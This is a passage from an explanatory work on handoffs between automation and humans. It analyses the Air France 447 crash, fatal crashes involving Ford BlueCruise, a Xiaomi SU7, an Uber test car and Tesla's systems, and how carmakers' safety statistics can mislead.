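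In 97 of the 323 rapid approaches, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them. The recordings don't show whether a sensor, the tracking software or something else was responsible. In these cases, the car may have been unable to detect the risk of a collision, leaving the driver to notice it.

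## What does the crash of Air France 447 show about sudden handoffs?

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Its autopilot had switched off in cruise, and within a minute the pilot at the controls had pulled an airworthy aircraft into a stall. The flight recorders show almost to the second what the pilots did, but often not why. The fullest account is the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air-accident investigation agency.

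### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with three pilots so that they could take turns resting. Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC, the captain went on his break and left the two copilots in charge. The one flying was 32 and had 2,936 hours' experience, and the other was 37 and had 6,547. The autopilot was on, and they were at 35,000 feet at night, near the top of a cloud layer in a stormy region close to the equator.

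An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that take in the oncoming air. A computer compares the pressure in the tube with that of the surrounding air. The A330 has three heated probes, but ice crystals probably entered them faster than the heaters could clear the ice. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had not slowed down. The flight computers rejected the conflicting speeds, and the autopilot disconnected at 2 h 10 min 05 s.

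| Time (UTC) | Since the handoff | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 s | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying takes over and soon pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | 11 s | His colleague says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 s | The left-hand speed display works again |
| 2:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 2:11:42 | 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops seconds later |
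| 2:12:02 | 1 min 57 s | The pilot flying says he has no more displays |
| 2:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot's first pull raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop climbing. When the stall warning came back, he applied full thrust and pulled again. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, then fell while he mostly held the nose up. None of the three pilots mentioned the stall warning.

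Ice got into the aircraft's probes, and the computers reacted to the bad readings as their designers intended. The last values in BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), a short summary of the recordings, show the nose pointing 16.2 degrees above the horizon. Popular retellings sometimes wrongly say that ice froze the aircraft's software or that the aircraft went into a nosedive.

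### How an aircraft falls with its nose up

A wing produces lift only while it meets the air at a moderate angle, called the angle of attack. If the angle grows too large, lift drops and the wing stalls. Roughly,

angle of attack = angle of the nose − angle of the flight path,

with both measured upwards from the horizontal. In cruise the nose of flight 447 was 2.5 degrees up and the path was level, so the angle of attack was about 2.5 degrees. At the end the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet a minute and moving over the ground at 107 knots. Both are about 55 metres a second, so its path sloped down at 45 degrees. Ignoring wind, the angle of attack was 16 − (−45), or about 61 degrees. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to push the nose down, so something closer to the nosedive of the retellings might have saved the aircraft if it had come early enough.

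The climb caused the stall by using up speed. In level flight, lift has to balance weight:

weight = *K* × air pressure × *C* × *M*²,

where *K* is a constant for the aircraft, *M* is its speed as a fraction of the speed of sound, and *C* is a lift coefficient that rises with the angle of attack until the wing stalls. The aircraft was at about Mach 0.80 when the autopilot disconnected. When the left-hand display recovered, it showed Mach 0.68. Since (0.80/0.68)² is 1.38, the wing needed a lift coefficient 38 percent higher to hold the aircraft level, and more still because the air was thinner 2,000 feet up. There is little room for this at cruising altitude. At Mach 0.8, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that sets off the stall warning.

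An A330 pilot's side-stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under "normal law", which usually applies, the computers limit the angle of attack so that the aircraft won't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. This limit depends on reliable airspeed readings. When flight 447 lost them, the computers switched to "alternate law", which has a stall warning but no such limit. In this version of alternate law, the stick also controlled roll more directly than under normal law.

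The pilot took over an aircraft that responded differently from the one he was used to, rather like the Stanford drivers whose steering ratio had changed. He had less warning than they did. His colleague read out the change of law about 11 seconds after the handoff, but BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have absorbed what it meant, and may have still believed that the aircraft couldn't stall.

He also lacked a cue that conventional controls would have given him. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds altitude as the speed falls has to pull back harder and harder, and can feel the stall coming. In alternate law, the A330 adjusts its tail surface to hold its flight path, so it can slow into a stall without any extra pull from the pilot.

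### A stall warning that stopped as the stall got worse

The stall warning is a synthetic voice repeating "stall", followed by a noise like a cricket. It sounded briefly twice in the first ten seconds because the pilot had pulled the nose up. The pilot's colleague asked, "What is that?" The warning should have continued for several more seconds, but the angle of attack that triggers it depends on Mach number. With all three probes iced up, the computers were using Mach numbers that were far too low. This raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, so the warning cut out.

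Starting 46 seconds after the handoff, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped as the angle of attack was passing 40 degrees, just as the captain, who had not seen the problem develop, was sitting down. Air was reaching the speed probes from so steeply below that all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots. The designers had set the system to ignore the angle-of-attack sensors in that case, because the sensors need enough airflow to work and could otherwise cause false alarms.

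For the rest of the flight, the warning worked backwards. If the pilot pushed the nose down, which was correct, the measured speeds rose above 60 knots and the warning came back on. If he pulled up, it stopped. BEA counted ten more activations, and the pilot responded to at least two of them by pulling up.

The alarm's reversal probably did not cause the accident, though it is the most memorable detail. Before it began to reverse, the alarm had been right for 54 seconds and nobody had acted on it. The BEA judges that by then only a very determined crew that understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered. The silence mattered more for the captain, who had missed the start and had to work out what was happening from the instruments and his colleagues' voices.

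### Why did the pilot keep pulling?

When something sudden and alarming happens, people may react physically before they understand it. BEA attributes the force of the pilot's first inputs to this startle effect, made worse by his lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude. He had been uneasy about the weather for some time and had wanted to climb above it. The iced probes also made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, which gave him a reason to pull up, though the aircraft's actual altitude had barely changed.

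Such reactions can apparently be automatic. Two years after the Air France 447 crash, a gust set off the overspeed warning on an A340 flying from Caracas to Paris (Jackman, 2012, *Startle Effect*). The pilot who was not supposed to be flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled his stick up to three-quarters of the way back for six seconds. He later said he didn't remember doing it.

But that pull lasted six seconds. Startle is a good explanation for the beginning of flight 447's climb and a poor one for what came after, and BEA admits that the persistence is much harder to understand. The investigators ruled out a badly adjusted seat with reasonable certainty. They list other possibilities without choosing between them:

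- The pilot's attention was taken up by keeping the wings level, which he struggled to do with large movements of the stick from side to side.
- He was carrying out, more or less consciously, the climb he had wanted before the handoff.
- He was following the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to steer. The bars vanished and reappeared several times, and while the stall warning was sounding they called for a climb.
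- He thought the aircraft was going too fast. He said at one point that he had the impression of speed, reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the airbrakes.

The pilots could plausibly have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. A stalling wing shakes the aircraft, and pilots learned in training to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall, although on the A330 it happens only near a stall. One of the first messages on the crew's screen also gave a maximum speed but no minimum.

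The computers had detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law. Meanwhile, an alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the handoff and the continuous stall warning. The crew had one simple failure, which ended within about a minute, but the messages and alerts made it look like a string of separate failures.

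The second pilot might have interrupted the sequence of errors, and nearly did. He was the first to say that the aircraft was climbing. But the two side-sticks on an A330 don't move together, and in a dark cockpit he could hardly see how his colleague was moving the other one. He told his colleague to go down without giving a target angle or altitude, went back to the messages, and then concentrated on calling the captain. At one point he took over the controls. The pilot flying took them back almost at once, and neither said anything about it.

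The captain had made this harder by leaving without clearly telling both men who was in charge. The rules put the pilot flying in command, but his colleague had more than twice his experience and a management post at the airline. After the handoff, the more experienced pilot began to lead, though no one had agreed that he should. Norman's imaginary first officer would mention an odd correction only if he knew what the other pilot was doing and felt it was his place to speak.

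Both copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator in the previous six months. The exercise took place at low altitude and followed a known scenario, and the simulated fault produced no messages on the screen. Air France pilots told the investigators that the exercise involved little or no surprise. The copilots had therefore practised the response, which was to switch off the automatic systems and set a standard nose angle and thrust, but they had not practised recognising when to use it at night, among other alarms. They also had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

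### How other crews coped with the same handoff

Ice had blocked the probes of other Airbuses before. BEA examined 13 such events on A330s and A340s for which it had crew reports and recorded data:

| | Events out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The autopilot disconnected by itself | 13 |
| The aircraft stayed within its safe limits | 13 |
| The stall warning sounded | 9 |
| The crew deliberately descended | 5 |
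| The crew failed to identify unreliable airspeed | 4 |
| The data or the crew's account showed the correct procedure | 0 |

Thirteen other crews got the same sudden handoff and none crashed, which is a strong argument against treating the crash of flight 447 as the normal result. Most kept the nose about where it was or descended a little, and the airspeed readings came back. The longest continuous loss of those readings lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds, more than three times as long as flight 447's.

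They managed this without using the procedure that was supposed to protect them. Some of the other crews who gave statements said they couldn't tell which procedure applied, or saw no point in a procedure for unreliable speeds when the speeds were plainly wrong. Many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. Much like these crews, the flight 447 crew were surprised, didn't use the procedure and ignored the first short warnings, but they differed in making a sustained climb.

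In a fourteenth case, in 2003, the difference was smaller. Both pilots of an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the angle of attack to 10 degrees. They pushed down hard when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. BEA left this flight out of the 13 because it had no report from the crew.

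Thirteen safe outcomes are too few to show that the handoff was safe. If each event had the same chance *q* of ending in loss of control, the chance of 13 safe outcomes in a row would be (1 − *q*)¹³, which falls to 5 percent when *q* is about 0.21. The record is therefore just compatible with a failure rate of one in five. To show with the same confidence that crews fail less than 2 percent of the time, the break-even rate in the example of the thousand hazards, BEA would have needed about 150 events without a loss. Adding flight 447 and calling the rate 1 in 14 would also be wrong, because the crash is the reason anyone collected the other cases, and several known events had too little data to include.

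Before the crash, the industry found the same record reassuring. Airbus learned of 16 incidents in cruise between February 2005 and March 2009, nine of them in 2008, in which ice or water might have blocked at least two probes. Airbus kept the failure in the category "major", a classification based on the assumption that crews were trained in the procedure. On 30 March 2009 the European regulator agreed that airlines need not replace the probes. Since every flight had landed safely, nobody noticed that crews were not following the procedure. BEA lists this failure to learn from earlier events first among the factors behind the accident.

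People who oversee handoffs can easily take a run of good outcomes as proof that humans are a dependable safeguard, but the machine may simply have been in a state that left room for error when the automation disconnected. BEA's simulation suggests that this was true of flight 447. If the pilot had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its nose angle and altitude would have changed little.

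### Had the pilots lost their skill?

The crash has become the standard example of automation dependence, in which pilots let a computer fly for so long that they forget how. Some evidence supports this reading. In the 30 days before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 61 hours, with two take-offs and one landing. Almost all the rest of that time must have been cruise, which airliners fly on autopilot. An internal Air France safety review, which BEA cites, found that some long-haul pilots had poor handling skills.

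But the copilots may never have had the necessary skills to lose. They had learned to recover from stalls in light aircraft and had encountered the approach to a stall in an airliner simulator at about 10,000 feet. There is no evidence that either had learned to fly an A330 by hand at 35,000 feet without speed readings. At high altitude, they were less like Bainbridge's former manual operators than like the next generation, who never acquired the skills.

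Lack of practice may not affect all flying skills equally. In an experiment published in 2014 by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Performance on these tasks was related to how often the pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying.

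Flight 447 partly fits this result. Its pilots noticed within about ten seconds that the airspeed readings were gone, but they never worked out what that implied or what the aircraft was doing. Their first mistake, however, was physical: one of them pulled far too hard on the stick. The pilots in the simulator knew they were being tested, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well pilots handle the controls in the first seconds after a shock.

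Skill decay explains only part of the crash. More hours of smooth manual flight would have given this crew a better feel for the controls in thin air, but would not have added a message about the airspeeds or kept the stall warning on below 60 knots. BEA recommended regular training in manual handling and stall recovery at high altitude. It also recommended exercises that surprise crews, a review of the flight director and the stall warning, and a study of whether pilots should have a direct display of the angle of attack.

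### Two courts, two answers

Air France and Airbus stood trial for involuntary manslaughter over the crash, and a Paris court acquitted both in 2023. The court found that the companies had been negligent but saw no proof of a certain causal link between their negligence and the crash, according to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026). It did hold them liable under civil law.

The Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal on 21 May 2026, after an eight-week trial the previous autumn. It found Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). It fined each company 225,000 euros, the maximum. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted.

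The judges faulted Airbus for underestimating how serious the probe failures were and for not telling airlines enough about them, according to Boursorama. They also found that crews had too little preparation for stalls at high altitude and that information about earlier incidents had not circulated properly, according to TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447*. According to BEA's report, Airbus had recommended a newer probe in September 2007 but did not require it, and Air France began replacing its probes on 27 April 2009. The airline finished the first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off.

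Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) contrasts the court's wide view of the causes with an investigation that focused mainly on the pilots. The difference looks smaller in the investigators' own text. Their sequence of events mostly covers what the crew did and failed to do, but they explain it largely by training, displays, alarms and the handling of earlier incidents. The law also forbids them to assign blame.

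The two courts disagreed more about what counts as a cause than about what happened. Newer probes might have prevented the handoff, and gentler inputs on the stick would have prevented the stall. A clear message about the speeds might also have prevented the stall. When several things each had to go wrong, any one of them can be called decisive. The first court treated the pilots' actions as a break between the companies' faults and the deaths, while the second treated them as a result of those faults. The second view is closer to the evidence from the other flights, where crew after crew had skipped the procedure. But that evidence is harder to reconcile with the word "solely", since 13 of those crews kept control with the same aircraft family and similar training.

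Danièle Lamy, who lost her son in the crash and leads the victims' association, said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the pilots after years as what some researchers call a "moral crumple zone". Air France and Airbus said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, according to *Vol AF447* (Dagouret, 2026). Airbus (2026) noted that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019 and that the ruling contradicted the 2023 judgment. The court reviews points of law, but a third trial of the evidence could follow if it faults the verdict. News outlets had reported no decision on the appeals by early December 2026.

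### Does any of this apply to a driver?

Drivers have neither a pilot's regular simulator training nor a colleague at the controls. This partly supports an argument that writers on self-driving often make, that if the trained pilots of flight 447 failed with minutes to spare, an ordinary driver with seconds has no chance.

The aircraft stayed in the air for 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the handoff, but recovery was easy only in the first 46 seconds, before the continuous stall warning began. After that, each second called for a stronger correction. Even so, 46 seconds is almost six times the 8 seconds that the woman on the motorway had before the blocked lane. At 90 km/h, her car would travel 1,150 metres in 46 seconds.

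In other ways the driver is better off. She can see the road, whereas the pilots had only instruments, some of them wrong. If she is confused, she can brake to a stop and at least avoid hitting anything ahead, but an airliner has to keep flying while its crew think. Most drivers also still steer by hand every day, while hardly any airline pilots fly by hand in cruise. That advantage will shrink if cars come to drive themselves from door to door.

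The two handoffs also make different mistakes dangerous. The A330 was stable when the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot's error was to do far too much. A car that stops steering on a bend, or has failed to detect a stopped lorry, needs the driver to act soon. The crash is therefore poor evidence about slow takeovers but better evidence about violent ones, like those of the drivers who swerved hard when they took over at 120 km/h in the BMW simulator.

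The ice that made Air France 447's autopilot disconnect also took away the airspeed readings the pilots needed to fly without it. In cars, too, one cause can impair both the automation and the driver, as when low sun dazzles the camera and the driver together. Experiments that hand over control in good visibility because of a crashed car ahead don't test this, and the takeover times they measure may be shorter than drivers would need in such cases.

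A system that checks for attention would not have caught the problem either. The BEA found no sign on the voice recording that the copilots were drowsy. Both were in their seats, talking about the weather ahead and adjusting the radar, and the pilot flying announced that he had the controls as soon as the autopilot disconnected.

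## What happened in road crashes where the driver was the last safeguard?

The pilots of Air France 447 knew at once that their autopilot had disconnected. In two fatal crashes of Ford cars in early 2024, the hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, never disconnected, and the drivers were probably attending to something else. Each car hit a stationary vehicle at motorway speed at night, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated both crashes. According to its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), cameras and electronic modules in the cars had recorded part of the last half-minute before impact.

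### Two stationary cars

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (roadworks) |
| Clear view of the stopped car | 1,300 feet, about 12 s | At least 524 feet, about 5 s |
| Last alert for looking away | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Braking or steering by car or driver | None | None |
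| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In San Antonio, the Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station when the car hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a straight, lit road with little traffic. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why he had stopped. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

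In Philadelphia, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. One of the two men was standing in the road and the other was getting out of his car when the Ford hit the Elantra. The NTSB estimates that the Ford's 23-year-old driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis.

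In both crashes, a driver just ahead had swerved out of the way. In San Antonio, that driver was controlling her own speed because her car had no cruise control. She changed lanes faster than usual but didn't jerk the wheel. In Philadelphia, that driver missed the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers.

The San Antonio hazard was fairly easy to avoid for a driver who was watching the road. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the Ford needed about 70 metres to stop. Its driver had a clear view for 396 metres, which gave him almost 10 seconds to notice the Honda and realise that it wasn't moving before he had to brake. The Philadelphia driver had about 2.9 seconds, or less if the swerving car was blocking her view. At the 45 mph limit, she would have had 6.7 seconds.

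Even late braking might have saved lives. The NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 mph that starts braking hard 146 feet before a stationary vehicle hits it at about 39 mph. According to a study it cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 percent at 74 mph and under 1 percent at 39 mph.

### Why the cars didn't ask for help

BlueCruise never alerted either driver to take over for the stopped cars. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and Ford worried that cars would brake hard for no reason in fast traffic. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but it didn't mention this limitation.

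Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, and on these cars it could in principle act at any speed. It brakes only when the camera and radar together detect a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems of this kind to reach that confidence for a stationary car at night and at high speed. So above 65 mph the driver was nearly the only safeguard against a stopped car, and he could not have learned this from the manual.

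The Philadelphia car's log covers the last two seconds before impact. At first the car was tracking a moving vehicle, probably the one that had just swerved out of the lane. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, it detected nothing ahead. It detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 metres away, but with a confidence of 0, and braking requires 5. It requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, but the log doesn't record whether the warning sounded. The same module in the San Antonio car saved no data, so nobody knows whether that car gave a warning.

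The cruise control was ignoring a stationary car, as Ford intended, so it may not have failed under SAE International's definition, even though for the drivers it failed without warning.

### How the drivers passed the attention check

BlueCruise tracked the drivers' gaze with a camera on the steering column and alerted them after they had looked away from the road for 5 seconds. But a 0.2-second glance at the windscreen normally restarted the count, so a driver could in principle look away for 4.8 seconds out of every 5 and never get an alert.

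In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at these places in turn:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The system rated the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Taking into account the two alerts he had received earlier, the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

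He looked at the road too briefly each time to learn much. Drivers can tell that a car ahead has stopped mainly by how fast its image grows, and the Honda's grew by only about an eighth during his first glance. By the end of the second glance he was 40 metres away, too close to stop. The NTSB also cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens of people driving by hand. Those who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard, and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and never crashed.

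The second alert came 8 seconds before impact, when the car was still about 270 metres from the Honda and he could have stopped gently. But the alert was only a warning that he had been looking away, and three seconds later he was looking at the screen again.

The Philadelphia driver passed the check in another way. The camera recorded her gaze as on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. A picture it took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had a man sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone held there, and the system consistently classed his gaze as forward. They never got access to the driver's own phone, and her records show no call or text at the time, so the phone is a likely but unproven explanation.

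The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes, as in every Level 2 crash it had previously investigated. But people also drive drunk and look at screens in ordinary cars. About 30 percent of American road deaths between 2020 and 2023 were in crashes involving a drunk driver, and the Philadelphia driver might well have crashed even if she had been steering herself. The case against the automation is stronger in the San Antonio crash. That driver was apparently sober and knew the system, and someone who has to steer at 75 mph would find it hard to look away for four seconds out of five.

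### A warning with seconds to spare

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, China, killing all three people inside. This car's assisted-driving system did warn the driver. CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025) gives the timeline that Xiaomi published:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
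| 22:27:17 | The system is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Alert to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle, with a request to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turning the wheel 22 degrees left with the brake pedal 31% down |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1 degree to the right, with the brake pedal 38% down |
| 22:44:26–28 | The car hits the barrier |

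The driver's first input came about one second after the warning, and the impact came two to four seconds after the warning. News reports differ within that range. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) gives no more than three seconds from warning to impact, while KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact three seconds after the driver took over. The timeline comes from Xiaomi itself and uses only whole seconds, so a more exact figure would be a guess.

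Whether the driver could have stopped depends on how long after the warning the impact came. Suppose the car held 116 km/h for the first second after the warning and then slowed evenly to 97 km/h, its speed at impact according to KrASIA. If the impact came four seconds after the warning, the barrier was about 120 metres away when the warning sounded. A driver who reacted in one second and then braked hard needed about 97 metres, so stopping was just possible. If the impact came after two seconds, the barrier was only about 62 metres away, and the same driver would still have hit it at about 85 km/h.

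One second is a very fast takeover, compared with an average of 2.72 seconds in the 129 mostly simulator studies. The problem was how little time the driver had after the warning. Chinese government guidelines from September 2024 suggested at least 10 seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control, according to TechNode, and the car would have covered about 320 metres in that time. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) reports that the crash led Chinese regulators to finalise stricter rules.

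The partial braking looks like the hurried takeovers in the simulator experiments, where drivers acted before they had a clear plan. But pedal position isn't the same as braking force, and the timeline doesn't show how much of the roadworks the driver could see in the dark.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

In an earlier crash, the warning came even later. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a wide road at night. The car was driving itself, and Uber was paying an operator to sit behind the wheel and step in. The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone.

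The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed the car to wait a second before any emergency braking, so that it wouldn't brake for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act during that second. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her. The NTSB blamed the operator's inattention, along with Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators.

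Ford and Uber both limited the car's automatic braking because false alarms are dangerous, and both relied on a person to handle the cases where the car would not brake as a result. This approach works only if the person is watching at that moment, and in Tempe even someone paid to watch the road was not watching it.

### Tesla's warnings under investigation

The American regulator NHTSA has opened two inquiries into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and both partly concern how well the car warns its driver. The first began in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, according to 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). By March 2026 it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA raised it that month to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. This is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pursues a recall. The inquiry was still under way in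 October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

Tesla's software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust is degrading its cameras' view and warn the driver. NHTSA is examining whether it does this reliably and whether the warning is adequate. In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). One subject was a 2024 change that turned the degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Removing the sound could matter a lot, since drivers in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues took over more than a second sooner when they could hear or feel the takeover request.

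Low sun can impair the automation and the driver at the same time, as ice impaired both the autopilot and the crew on Air France 447. A driver who gets no warning may then assume that the car can still detect what she can't see.

NHTSA opened the second inquiry in October 2025 after 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or turning into oncoming lanes. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people. In a letter to Tesla that December, NHTSA (2025) asked how early the car shows what it is about to do and whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash.

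Even an attentive driver may have little time to intervene. Suppose a car is approaching a red light at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second. To stop gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it should start braking 30 metres before the line. It can stop in about 11 metres if it brakes hard. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake therefore has 19 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to notice that it hasn't and start braking hard. If she brakes earlier, she will often be overriding a car that was about to stop anyway.

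In a letter to Tesla, the director of NHTSA's defects office also questioned a feature that suggested switching on Full Self-Driving to drivers who seemed drowsy (Topka, 2025). Drowsy drivers may benefit from help with steering, but they are poorly suited to supervising the system. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed California freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though investigators had not confirmed that it was engaged.

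### Does partial automation prevent crashes overall?

Individual crashes can't show whether partial automation makes driving more or less dangerous, because nobody investigates the crashes it prevents. Answering that question requires comparing crash rates, but cars with partial automation nearly always have automatic emergency braking too. Good evidence shows that emergency braking and collision warnings reduce crashes. It is harder to determine whether automated steering reduces them further.

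In a 2024 study, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. The partially automated cars were 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs. After she adjusted for differences such as headlight quality, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates, according to the NTSB's summary. IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature rather than a safety feature.

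This is the most useful kind of comparison, since it sets similar cars against each other, but it could easily miss a real effect. It compares cars that have the system with cars that don't, whether or not the driver was using it. Suppose owners use partial automation for 20 percent of their miles, all on motorways, and that motorways have half as many crashes per mile as other roads. Those miles then produce only 11 percent of the crashes:

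0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.11.

If the system prevented 30 percent of them, or caused 30 percent more, the car's total crash rate would change by about 3 percent. That change would be hard to detect among all the other differences between cars and drivers.

The cars in the study are also old. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't guarantee a better result. The NTSB cites research comparing an earlier and a later system from the same maker. Drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with the later one, which could steer for longer without interruption, as the automation conundrum predicts. The absence of a measurable benefit could therefore mean that the automation does nothing for safety, or that its good and bad effects roughly cancel out.

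### How a system that does nothing can look seven times safer

Carmakers give much more favourable figures. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that its system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and that it had safely enabled more than half a billion miles of travel. But inattention is most of the handoff problem, so a fair test has to include users who don't pay attention.

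Ford had reported three fatal crashes by then in which its automation was suspected to be on. Dividing three by half a billion miles gives 0.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The American average is roughly one death per 100 million miles, but that includes all roads, while hands-free BlueCruise works only on motorways, which are safer than most. With only three crashes, the true rate could also plausibly be a fifth as high or three times as high. And the reports may include cars in a hands-on mode whose miles Ford didn't count.

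Tesla has made bolder claims. Its finance chief reportedly said that a car using Full Self-Driving was ten times safer than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk displayed a chart claiming 85 percent fewer crashes. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal set out several objections, drawing on an investigation by Reuters:

- Tesla counted crashes of its own cars in which an airbag went off, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category that includes many milder crashes.
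- It compared its cars with all American cars, which are much older on average and often lack modern safety features.
- It counted a crash only if the system was on at impact or within the previous 5 seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- It relied on data sent by the car, which may never arrive if the crash destroys the transmitter.

The third objection is the most relevant to handoffs. If a driver takes over 7 seconds before impact, steers badly and crashes, Tesla's method counts the crash as human driving. In the Leeds experiment, drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after a handoff, so some of these crashes may well be attributable to the automation. But a long window would wrongly include crashes that the automation had nothing to do with.

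A crash in Ohio in May 2025 shows how hard it can be to decide whether a crash involved automation. A Ford pickup hit a guardrail on an exit ramp and rolled over. The driver said the cruise control had made the truck accelerate. Ford told NHTSA that data from the truck showed he had switched the cruise control off and pressed the accelerator all the way down. It told The Wall Street Journal that neither BlueCruise nor the cruise control was active in the last 20 seconds before the crash. If the automation was on in the 10 seconds before that, the crash would count if the cutoff were 30 seconds before impact, but not if it were 5.

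Small biases multiply. Suppose a carmaker sells a system that has no effect on safety whatever, and compares its customers' crashes with the national average. These figures are invented:

| Difference between the two groups | How much safer it makes the system look |
|---|---|
| Only airbag crashes count for the system, but all towed cars count for the average | 2 times |
| The system's cars are newer and have automatic braking | 1.5 times |
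| Customers use the system mostly on motorways | 2 times |
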